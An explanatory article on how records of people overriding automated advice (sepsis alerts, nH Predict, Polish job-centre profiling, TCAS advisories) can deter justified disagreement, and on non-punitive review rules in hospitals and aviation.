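# Non-punitive review of logged disagreements between people and automation

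## What a logged disagreement is, and what just culture means

Non-punitive review means examining records of people's work under a rule that the findings will not lead to discipline, except in cases stated in advance. Airlines apply such rules to flight recorder data, and some hospitals apply similar ones to staff reports of medical errors. The question of whether records can be used for discipline now also comes up wherever software advises a person who makes the final decision, because the software can usually record whether the person took its advice. An employer can use those records to find out where the software goes wrong, but also which employees disobey it.

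### A sepsis alert at UC Davis

In June 2023 Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the algorithm didn't account for the patient's leukaemia. According to her account, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol when the system flagged a patient. She needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

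The hospital gave the Journal a different account, saying that the algorithm is a starting point and that drawing blood after an alert is recommended but not required. It said a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol makes no sense for a patient should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician. It also said nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the act is "blatantly against standards of care."

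In both accounts, the nurse calls a physician and some overrides can still lead to discipline. They differ on whether she needed the physician's permission or only had to make contact, and on whether she could be disciplined for any override that proved wrong or only for blatant ones. Becker's Hospital Review names no nurse whom the hospital had disciplined, so there is no actual case to settle the question. Beebe also had a stake in the wider argument because she represented the California Nurses Association at UC Davis. Still, her fear could be reasonable even if the hospital was sincere about its policy. A nurse has to decide before the test result exists, and she cannot know what a manager would call blatant if the patient later died of the sepsis she had discounted.

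An *override* is a decision that goes against an automated recommendation, whether or not the decision turns out to be right. A *logged disagreement* is a stored record that a person did something other than what an automated system advised. An *override log* is the stored set of recommendations, the decisions people made about them, and any reasons they gave.

Beebe complied with the alert rather than overriding it, so any log would presumably show an alert, a blood draw and a negative result, which would look like a nurse obeying a false alarm. Her story is closer to a *chilling effect*, in which people follow advice they believe is wrong because they fear the consequences if a record shows them going against it. It is not a pure case, because she also believed she needed a physician's approval, which would be an obstacle even for a nurse with no fear of discipline.

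*AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026), published in Scientific American, describes an actual override. After a sepsis flag, a charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, warned that her failing kidneys could not handle the fluid, and refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead. Hart believes this averted a life-threatening complication. His refusal counts as an override even though nobody can know what the fluids would have done.

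It is hard to say how common such conflicts are. The nurses' union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. In a 2024 survey by the union of more than 2,300 nurses, 40 percent of those whose hospitals used predictive scores said they could not modify a score to reflect their own judgment. Because the union conducted both surveys and campaigns against how hospitals deploy AI, the percentages are weak evidence about nurses in general. They also concern permission to override, not fear of doing so. In its *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024), the union asked for a right to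 override AI when clinically appropriate, without threat of discipline or discharge for using that right.

The difficulty is that an organisation can use the same record for learning and for discipline. Suppose a hospital logged every sepsis alert on an oncology ward for a year. Reviewers who sorted the log by diagnosis might find that nurses override most alerts for leukaemia patients and that most of these patients turn out not to have sepsis, which would be a good reason to adjust the model. They could also sort it by nurse to see who departs from protocol most often. A nurse deciding whether to override an alert does not know how reviewers will use the log later.

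### Flight data monitoring

Airlines faced this problem decades earlier. In 1958 the US Civil Aeronautics Administration mandated flight data recorders, which investigators used to reconstruct accidents. The first recorders captured only time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the time of radio transmissions. Some airlines then began to read recordings from uneventful flights as well, starting with British Airways and TAP Air Portugal in the early 1960s, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). This practice is called *flight data monitoring* (FDM), or flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) in the United States.

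A report by the US General Accounting Office, reprinted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998), describes how airlines monitored flight data by the late 1990s. Onboard equipment recorded up to hundreds of parameters. A ground computer checked the data for about 40 to 80 predefined events, such as the descent rate on approach, and a monitoring team looked into any value beyond the airline's threshold. Airlines wanted to find problems before they caused an accident. One airline found that its crews descended too fast much more often at one runway than elsewhere, and traced this to the air traffic control procedure. It took the finding to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and the approach procedure was changed.

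The data that revealed a bad procedure also showed how each crew had flown it. Pilots' unions feared that the FAA would use the data for enforcement and that managers would use it to punish pilots. Airlines also feared enforcement, and both groups worried that journalists and lawyers would obtain the data. The General Accounting Office concluded that these unresolved questions were the main obstacle to flight data programmes at the major US airlines. Only four US airlines had a programme at the time, compared with about 33 airlines elsewhere. From January 2005 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, made flight data analysis a standard for airliners above 27,000 kilograms, on condition that the programmes were non-punitive and protected the sources of the data.

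Flight data monitoring (FDM) is a good but inexact precedent for override logs. It mostly detects departures from limits the airline has set, and only sometimes a pilot's response to a machine's warning. Its way of handling records can be applied to override logs more easily than its definition of what to record.

### Just culture, blame-free policies and non-punitive review

A *just culture* is a policy under which an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but does punish reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued that organisations need one to get people to report errors. An organisation that has had no recent accidents can stay alert to danger only by collecting data on errors and near misses. Much of that data has to come from the people doing the work, who will withhold it if they expect reprisals.

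Reason called a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, because a small proportion of unsafe acts are egregious (sabotage, for example, or reckless non-compliance) and a workforce would not find a blanket amnesty credible. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he added that no-blame policies had failed to confront people who wilfully and often repeatedly behaved dangerously. He estimated that only around 10 percent of the acts contributing to bad events were culpable. He offered this as a general indication from aviation organisations and cited no study.

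David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, brought the idea to hospital executives. His *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001) defined disciplinary action as harm that an authority dispenses to deter future undesirable conduct. It follows that discipline works best on people who choose to take a risk, and does little to prevent unintended slips. Marx quoted the opposing argument that the prospect of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care. He answered that hospitals gain more from hearing about the error, and noted that many organisations trying to learn from mistakes had raised the threshold for discipline to recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Later writers have added tests for classifying particular acts.

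Overrides are hard to classify as honest mistakes. Unlike a nurse who misreads a dose, a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert does so deliberately, and if the hospital treats its protocol as a rule, she has knowingly broken it. Some protections exclude deliberate violations. The FAA, for example, waives penalties for pilots who report their own violations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, but only if the violation was inadvertent. A hospital that applied this condition to its override log would protect almost nobody, since practically every entry is deliberate.

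Marx, writing about rules rather than algorithms, argued that some intentional violations are right, as when a clinician has to break a policy to save a patient. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he went further and said that organisations have to support non-compliance in some cases. He thinks what matters is the risk the person knowingly took. Just culture has to include this support for justified non-compliance if it is to be useful to people who override software.

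People often confuse just culture, blame-free policies and non-punitive review. If a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert without looking at the patient, she isn't disciplined under a blame-free policy. Under a just culture, the hospital may decide that she was reckless and discipline her, using the override log as evidence unless another rule prevents it. Non-punitive review restricts how that log can be used. Reviewers may not pass her entry on for discipline unless it falls under a stated exception, but a complaint from a colleague who saw what happened could still start a disciplinary case. The FAA made this distinction in a 1995 policy letter on FOQA. It promised not to take enforcement action based on information from the programmes, but reserved the right to use information from other sources.

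So just culture is a rule about conduct, while non-punitive review is a rule about how a record may be used, and an organisation can have either without the other. People probably confuse the two because of the exceptions to non-punitive review. Agreements between US airlines and pilots' unions typically bar punitive use of flight data unless the data show wilful misconduct or a serious violation of standard procedure, which is close to where a just culture would draw the line.

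### Safety reports and automatic logs

A *safety report* is an account of an event filed by the person involved. Even where the law requires a report, it exists only if that person writes it, so punishment can easily deter reporting. Reason quotes Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways, who worked on aviation reporting schemes and warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of useful reports. Marx cites the physician Lucian Leape's testimony to Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 percent of major errors. Marx writes that health care workers often report only what they cannot conceal.

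Removing punishment can also increase reporting. After Denmark changed its law to allow confidential, non-punitive reporting, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. The Danish system also made it an offence not to report, so the removal of punishment cannot account for the whole increase.

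An automatic log does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. British Airways had a system that scanned the recorder data from every flight for events outside safe norms, which, as Reason points out, bypassed the need for human reporting. A pilot who fears such a system cannot withhold an entry, but can avoid creating one by flying differently. Some pilots seem to do this. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) lists among its findings that pilots avoid flying by hand in normal operations because they do not want to trigger flight data monitoring alerts. This finding is self-reported, and choosing the autopilot is not the same as obeying a recommendation. Still, pilots reported this two decades after ICAO told its member states to make these programmes non-punitive.

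The same reasoning applies to an override log. The software records overrides automatically, so if a hospital punishes nurses based on the log, they can't protect themselves by not reporting. Their only reliable protection is to follow the alert, even when they think it is wrong. Punishment then affects their decisions instead of their reporting, and patients bear the harm. This is hard to detect from the log, because frightened nurses and an excellent algorithm would both produce a high rate of agreement.

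An aviation safety handbook that Flight Safety Foundation quotes counts deterring nonstandard behaviour as a merit of FOQA. Deterrence is a persuasive aim for excessive speed on approach, where the airline has good reason to think the limit is right. It is much less persuasive for overrides, because the person may be right and the software wrong, and a nurse who is afraid of the log will stop raising sound objections as well as poor ones.

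Evidence about reporting therefore cannot replace evidence about decisions. Danish controllers wrote far more reports under the new law, but the figures do not show whether controllers handled any aircraft differently. A study of overrides would have to measure what people decided and how often they were right.

The reasons people give in an override log, like safety reports, depend on their candor. The General Accounting Office observed that an airline can learn what happened to an aircraft from flight data, but is more likely to learn why from crew reports. Marx expected that if an employer disciplined every intentional departure from policy, employees would say they had been following procedure. A nurse who expects to be punished can likewise pick the safest reason on the override menu, whatever she thought at the time. A hospital that punished overrides would still have an accurate count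 of those that occurred, but it would know much less about why they did.

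## How a record of disagreement can push people to defer

A nurse who disagrees with an alert can make the mistake of overriding advice that was right or following advice that was wrong. Whether an override log changes what she does depends on how much trouble she expects from each mistake. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this more exactly.

### A model of the choice

Let p be the nurse's own estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong. She can make two mistakes, overriding advice that was right or following advice that was wrong, and each does the same harm, h, to the patient. She expects blame b_o for the first mistake and b_f for the second. Blame here means anything she would want to avoid, such as a reprimand, a lawsuit or the loss of her job, measured in the same units as harm.

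If she overrides, she is mistaken only when the advice was right, which has probability 1 − p. Her expected cost is therefore (1 − p)(h + b_o). If she follows, her expected cost is p(h + b_f). Overriding costs her less when

p > (h + b_o) / (2h + b_o + b_f)

With h set to 1, the threshold moves like this:

| Blame for a wrong override (b_o) | Blame for wrongly following (b_f) | She overrides when p exceeds |
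|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

A clinician who expects no blame overrides advice whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right, which is also best for patients. If she expects blame only for wrong overrides, she follows advice even when she thinks it has a 50 to 75 percent chance of being wrong. Suppose she faces ten alerts and correctly gives each a 60 percent chance of being wrong. Overriding all ten would lead to about four mistakes and following all ten to about six, but she still follows them. If she expects blame only for wrongly following advice, she overrides some advice that she thinks is probably right.

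Equal blame brings the threshold back to 0.5. In this model it is unequal blame that tilts the choice, and not blame as such.

A log can make blame unequal even if the employer's penalties stay the same. Suppose the penalty for a wrong override is 4, but managers hear about only one in ten wrong overrides. The expected blame is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.58. If a log lets managers find half of the wrong overrides, the expected blame rises to 2 and the threshold to 0.75. The log would also raise b_f if somebody checked the followed recommendations just as carefully. But overrides are easier to search for because each one is an exception, while a wrongly followed alert is among thousands of entries of ordinary compliance.

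Some organisations also burden people for overrides that prove right, for example by requiring a written justification or by counting every override against a target. If this burden is k and there is no other blame, the threshold becomes (h + k) / 2h. A burden of 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.75, the same level as a blame of 2 for wrong overrides only. With a burden of 1, she never overrides, however sure she is.

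The model leaves out a lot, including anxiety, any effort not counted in k, and the option of asking a colleague. It also uses the nurse's estimate of p without adjustment, but if she is overconfident, patients may be better off when she defers more. Finally, it simply adds her fear for herself to her concern for the patient. A nurse who gave harm to the patient half as much weight would have a threshold of 0.83 instead of 0.75 in the second row of the table.

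Equal harm is probably the least realistic assumption. If wrongly dismissing a sepsis alert does four times as much harm as an unnecessary blood draw, the threshold is 0.8 even without blame. A nurse who follows an alert she thinks is probably wrong may therefore just be careful. Equal blame is also no longer neutral, because a blame of 5 for each mistake would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. Blame would have to be proportional to harm to leave her choice unchanged.

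### Case managers at naviHealth

Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, described an employer whose staff faced consequences for departing from an algorithm. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, managed nursing-home rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans receive Medicare. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with 6 million others in a database and predicted how long the patient would need to stay. A case manager ran the algorithm, gathered the records and decided whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop. A company physician made the final decision.

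Internal documents showed that in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted days. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days, together they could stay no more than 101. The target did not forbid any particular extension, but five extra days for one of those patients on intravenous antibiotics would have exceeded even the 2022 limit unless others left early.

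Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. This corresponds to the charge k in the model, which applies to right and wrong overrides alike. The employees' account also suggests that they had little to fear from wrongly following the prediction. A patient's appeal against a denial might have revealed that the prediction was too short, but by this account managers treated it as a failure to get the patient out on time and wanted to know why the patient had not been ready to go home.

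naviHealth fired one of these case managers, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, in the spring of 2023. She said the reason was that she had failed to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and had missed deadlines for filing documentation, which she put down to her caseload. Her dismissal therefore cannot show what the company would have done to someone whose only failing was to disagree with the algorithm.

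UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so, and said that medical directors based adverse decisions on Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked into why when someone missed it. But the target appeared in a document listing a case manager's own goals for 2023, and a company presentation tracked case managers against it each month, so employees very likely saw it as more than a company-wide figure.

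The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that it made people afraid is weaker. For that, the main story relies on three former employees, two of them anonymous. A lawsuit described by The Hospitalist also alleges that the company disciplined employees who departed from the predictions, but a complaint is not proof by itself, and naviHealth says the suit has no merit.

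Ross and Herman also had no count of cases in which a case manager thought a patient needed more time but kept quiet. Some did speak up. In 2021 employees in at least two states complained internally that physician reviewers were cutting off patients whom the employees had marked as not ready to leave. By the summer of 2023 the case managers in the company's presentation had gone above the 1 percent line. Someone might also stop asking for extensions because the requests usually fail, even if asking carries no penalty. The former case managers said that the company refused most of their requests.

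### Polish job centres

The override rate is known for Polish job centres, which used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to most programmes. The software's result was formally a suggestion, and the counsellor who interviewed the person could change it.

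Counsellors rarely altered the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites a 2015 ministry figure of 0.58 percent of cases, or about one in 170. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had altered a profile at least once, so many of them knew how.

A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that the system registers all such changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say counsellors were reluctant to change profiles partly because the justification took time and the ministry might check it. They don't mention the ministry punishing any counsellor, so it is unclear how much of the reluctance came from fear and how much from lack of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average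 profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, so typing even a few sentences would have made it noticeably longer.

By contrast, counsellors faced very few consequences for accepting a wrong profile. Unemployed people had no right to appeal against their profile, and some did not know which one they had. In the model's terms, k was small but certain, and b_f was close to zero.

The 0.58 percent figure undercounts disagreement, and so overstates deference, because counsellors could also influence the result before the software calculated it. The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records and the counsellor entered the rest, choosing from set answers that the unemployed person could not see. Homelessness, for example, was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work. Counsellors described ticking whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition", or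 making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. A counsellor who picks answers to get the profile she wants has in effect overruled the software, but the system records that she accepted its result.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied the system in 2015 using statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote the report, later wrote in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, that clerks used the tool in very different ways. Many treated the computer's result as final, others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. An official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) found that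 44 percent of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Staff can evidently leave the computer's result unchanged in more than 99 percent of cases even when many of them don't find the tool useful.

Research on why people accept computer recommendations has mostly focused on cognitive limits, such as a tendency to trust machines too much. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same Polish algorithm, found that policy, organisation, professional factors and the technology itself also shaped how caseworkers supervised it. The justification rule and the short interviews fit this finding better than they fit a theory that counsellors simply believed the computer. So removing punishment might not have raised the override rate much if the form and the lack of time had remained.

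### What mock jurors do

Blame can also come from outside the workplace. If a patient is harmed and sues, a stored AI result may let a jury see that the software was right and the clinician wrong. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested how jurors might react. They recruited 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine, to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

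Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it with no AI involved. Penn State, whose researchers worked on a follow-up, reports that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when he had agreed with the AI than when he had disagreed.

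This is close to the comparison in the model. The radiologist made the same error in both cases, once by overriding a correct AI result and once by following an incorrect one, and jurors blamed the override more. So b_o was larger than b_f, at least for missed findings. The experiment did not include a radiologist who reported a bleed that wasn't there, so it cannot show how jurors would treat someone who followed a false alarm.

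AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that when jurors learned how often the AI was wrong, they were less harsh on radiologists it had contradicted. One rate the researchers used was the false discovery rate, the share of an AI's positive findings that are false alarms. Suppose an AI flags 60 scans and 51 of the flags are false. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will be right 85 percent of the time. But the patient who sues is one of the other nine, and a juror who sees only that case may conclude that the radiologist ignored a reliable warning. The log entry for that patient alone would probably hurt the radiologist, but an override log covering all 60 scans could help.

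The way the radiologist worked also affected the verdicts. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* presented 282 participants with a hypothetical malpractice case. As Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes it, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, and in the other twice. He missed the bleed in both, but nearly 75 percent of participants found that he had failed in his duty of care after a single review, compared with 53 percent after two.

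The researchers did not test why. Perhaps jurors take a second look as a sign that the radiologist used his own judgment. If so, a log that stores only the AI's result and the final decision omits the second look, which would help him. The law professor Brian Sheppard, a co-author, told Radiology Business that hospitals could weigh such findings when they choose a workflow. A hospital that did so would be paying for the extra reading time partly to influence jurors, since the experiment did not test whether a second look catches more bleeds.

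All these verdicts came from people reading short hypothetical cases. In a real trial, expert witnesses would argue over the scan and the AI's reliability. A larger limitation is that the experiments measured blame, not radiologists' decisions. The verdicts could plausibly change how radiologists read scans, but only if radiologists knew about them and thought a lawsuit was likely enough to matter.

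### When following the AI is riskier

In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists gained little protection when the AI had missed the same finding, according to the podcast Code & Cure. This is consistent with jurors being harsher on radiologists who disagreed with the AI, because a radiologist who misses a finding is in roughly the same position if the AI also misses it as if there were no AI, and in a worse position if the AI catches it.

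Following the automation's advice is probably riskier when the person has obvious evidence that it is wrong. If Adam Hart, the Nevada emergency nurse, had given the fluids and been right about his patient's kidneys, he would have had to explain why he gave them. The alert and the charge nurse's instruction might have helped him, but Scientific American observes that clinicians have to deal with the aftermath of an alert even when the alert is hard to explain.

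Clinicians may expect blame whichever way they decide. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations in which practising British clinicians used a simulated AI tool and actors played the patients. Some consultations were about whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin, and others about whether to advise a caesarean section. The clinicians and actors all believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened, though no court had ruled on this.

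If the blame were equal, the model's threshold would stay at 0.5, but the clinician's expected loss would still rise. At p = 0.5, it is 0.5 with no blame and 1.5 with a blame of 2 for either mistake. She cannot avoid this loss in the model. A real clinician may be able to stop using the tool, which Lawton and colleagues consider the greatest threat to the adoption of AI in healthcare. They use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs the liability for other people's earlier decisions about an AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

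The same decision can also create opposite risks for an organisation and its employee. In one case that Ross and Herman describe, nH Predict estimated that an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder would need 16.6 days in a nursing home, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The federal agency that runs Medicare has since said that insurers may not end such care based on a prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. An insurer that follows the algorithm too closely therefore risks losing appeals and getting into trouble with its regulator, whereas a naviHealth case manager with a 1 percent target took a risk by asking for more days.

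## Detecting a disagreement and deciding what counts as one

The Polish ministry's 0.58 percent figure left out counsellors who got the profile they wanted by choosing suitable answers beforehand. Any count of disagreements depends on which actions the software stores and which of those someone has decided to call disagreements. Aviation has faced both problems. In one European study, the measured share of automated instructions that pilots followed rose from 38 to 55 percent when the researchers changed the scoring rule.

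### How flight data monitoring finds an event

In flight data monitoring, software on the ground flags an *event* when a recorded value, such as vertical speed, crosses the airline's limit. Suppose an airline defines an event as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute for at least three seconds below 500 feet. The software would flag a flight that descended at 1,010 feet per minute for four seconds, but not one that descended at 990 for twenty seconds.

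Airlines adapt these limits to their own procedures and aircraft types, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), by IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic. The same landing can therefore count as an event at one airline but not at another.

A flag only marks an event for an analyst to check. Recorded vertical speeds can be imprecise and jump between readings, so the analyst has to allow a margin before concluding that the pilots did anything unusual. A cockpit warning may itself have been false. For a collision warning, the analyst also checks whether the autopilot was flying the avoidance manoeuvre, because a poor response might then be the autopilot's. Air traffic control may have to supply data on what the other aircraft did. If questions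 remain, someone debriefs the crew, sometimes through an intermediary who keeps their names confidential.

### What a resolution advisory asks of a pilot

A pilot's response to a collision warning is the closest parallel in aviation to an AI override, because a machine gives a specific instruction that the pilot may or may not follow. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which transmit their altitude. It first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If a collision still seems possible, it issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), an instruction to climb, descend, level off or stay within certain vertical speeds. The RA usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their RAs so that one aircraft doesn't climb into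 the other.

A climb advisory normally calls for 1,500 feet per minute. Under ICAO's manual, pilots are expected to start responding within 5 seconds and then change their vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. If the advisory changes, they have 2.5 seconds to start responding. If it reverses or becomes more urgent, the expected acceleration is 0.35 g.

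Pilots may refuse a TCAS advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground warnings take precedence over TCAS, but a contrary instruction from air traffic control does not. Under ICAO's rules, pilots also can't refuse because they see the other aircraft, since they may be looking at the wrong one. US guidance has let crews decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and can stay clear. A decision that counts as non-compliance in Europe can therefore be legitimate in the United States.

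Company rules can differ as well. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe an incident in October 2016 in which two aircraft near Sudbury, Ontario, came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. One captain had manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory and reduced the vertical separation. The company's procedures permitted this, so a reviewer could record it both as a failure to follow TCAS and as compliance with the rules.

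The rules leave pilots little discretion partly because TCAS works well. IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five. A hospital would need comparable evidence about its software before it could reasonably treat most overrides as failures to comply.

Following a TCAS advisory can also mean departing from an air traffic controller's clearance. FAA guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation lists "fear of later FAA scrutiny" among the reasons a crew might be reluctant to follow one. In that situation, fear of the record would make pilots less likely to follow the automation's advice.

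### The EUROCONTROL radar study

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar data from the busy airspace of core Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder can send details of the advisory to the ground. After discarding corrupted and very short messages, the researchers had 1,176 first advisories that lasted 8 seconds or more.

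They scored the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed time after the advisory with the speed the advisory requires. Method B also accounts for the vertical speed when the advisory began and how much a pilot could have changed it in the time available. It adds a category for weak responses, in which the pilot changed the vertical speed in the right direction but by too little.

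| Score | A, 8 seconds | B, 8 seconds | A, 12 seconds | B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 37.9% | 55.0% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Too weak | 23.9% | 31.4% | 16.8% | 28.4% |
| No response | Included in "too weak" | 8.6% | Included in "too weak" | 5.7% |
| Opposite | 33.7% | 1.0% | 17.4% | 1.2% |
| Excessive | 4.5% | 3.9% | 10.7% | 11.0% |

The 8-second columns cover slightly different sets of advisories, 1,032 for Method A and 894 for Method B. But Michalski and Drozdowski also broke the results down by where the aircraft was registered, and for that breakdown they applied both methods to the same 1,029 advisories. In total, 388 (38 percent) were followed under Method A and 561 (55 percent) under Method B, so the gap comes from the scoring rule.

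Neither method could score another 144 advisories, which told pilots to avoid a range of vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include that range.

### How a correct response can fail

An acceleration of 0.25 g changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. At that rate, a pilot in level flight who receives a climb advisory needs 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 8.1 seconds including the 5 allowed for reacting. A pilot who does exactly what ICAO expects will be climbing at 1,448 feet per minute after 8 seconds, and would fail a test that required 1,500 by then.

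Method A allows a margin of 300 feet per minute, so this pilot passes. The margin doesn't help much if the aircraft was already moving the wrong way. The table below assumes a textbook response each time, with vertical speeds in feet per minute.

| Before the advisory | Advisory | After 8 seconds | Method A's score | Time needed to pass Method A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Climb | Climbing at 1,448 | Followed | 7.5 seconds |
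| Descending at 1,000 | Climb | Climbing at 448 | Not followed | 9.6 seconds |
| Descending at 2,000 | Climb | Descending at 552 | Opposite | 11.6 seconds |
| Climbing at 2,100 | Level off | Climbing at 652 | Opposite | 8.7 seconds |

Under Method B all four pilots are following the advisory. For a climb advisory, the vertical speed a pilot must reach after 8 seconds is the smaller of 1,200 and

v + (3 × 482.61) − 300

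where v is the vertical speed when the advisory began, with descents counted as negative. The 3 is the number of seconds left after the reaction time. For the pilot descending at 1,000 feet per minute, the target is a climb of 148, which she easily exceeds.

The last row of the table is realistic. Level-off advisories were about two thirds of the total, and TCAS typically issues them to aircraft approaching their assigned altitude too fast. Michalski and Drozdowski examined the level-off responses that Method A had scored as opposite and found an average starting vertical speed above 2,100 feet per minute. Most of these pilots did level off, but late. Not all of the late responses were good, and in their published example the pilot took more than 20 seconds to comply.

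In 12 seconds, a pilot can change the vertical speed by almost 3,400 feet per minute, which is enough for nearly any starting speed. At that point, the two methods give almost the same compliance rate. This suggests that much of the gap at 8 seconds came from measuring too early, although the 12-second figures leave out advisories that had already ended.

Pilots correctly followed no more than about a third of climb and descend advisories under either method, including the fairer one. Method B also shows which early failures were just slow responses. Of 66 pilots who were responding weakly to an upward level-off advisory at 8 seconds, 35 were following it at 12 seconds. But of 35 pilots who had not responded to a climb advisory at 8 seconds, 20 still had not responded at 12 seconds, two had begun to move the wrong way, and the advisory had ended for the other 13.

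Method B cannot correct the uncertain timing in the radar data. The radar picture updates every 4 seconds and the messages carry no timestamp, so an advisory could have begun at any point in the 4 seconds before it appeared. That uncertainty is longer than the 3 seconds Method B allows for acceleration. Aircraft recordings would be better, but Michalski and Drozdowski write that they are not generally available for logistic, commercial and legal reasons. If those legal reasons include the confidentiality rules that protect pilots, the rules also make it harder to replace an inaccurate score with a better one. SKYbrary's summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, says airborne data may be needed to decide which method is better.

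### How the stricter figures spread

The first edition of the study, in October 2020, used Method A alone. Drozdowski and Michalski reported in *What's Going On Up There?* that 58 percent of advisories were either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. The international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers, IFALPA and IFATCA, repeated the Method A figures in *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, writing that 34 percent "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction" and calling the trend alarming.

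Under Method B the figure was 1 percent. In Method A, "opposite" describes the direction the aircraft is still travelling, but readers will naturally take it to mean that the pilot did the reverse of the TCAS instruction. An airline that used the label in pilots' files would accuse many of them of something they had not done.

Method A is less misleading for comparing groups. Airline crews did better than business-jet crews under both methods, by 41 to 26 percent under A and 59 to 40 percent under B. A biased rule can still show where a problem is concentrated if the bias affects the groups about equally, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence for judging one person than for planning training.

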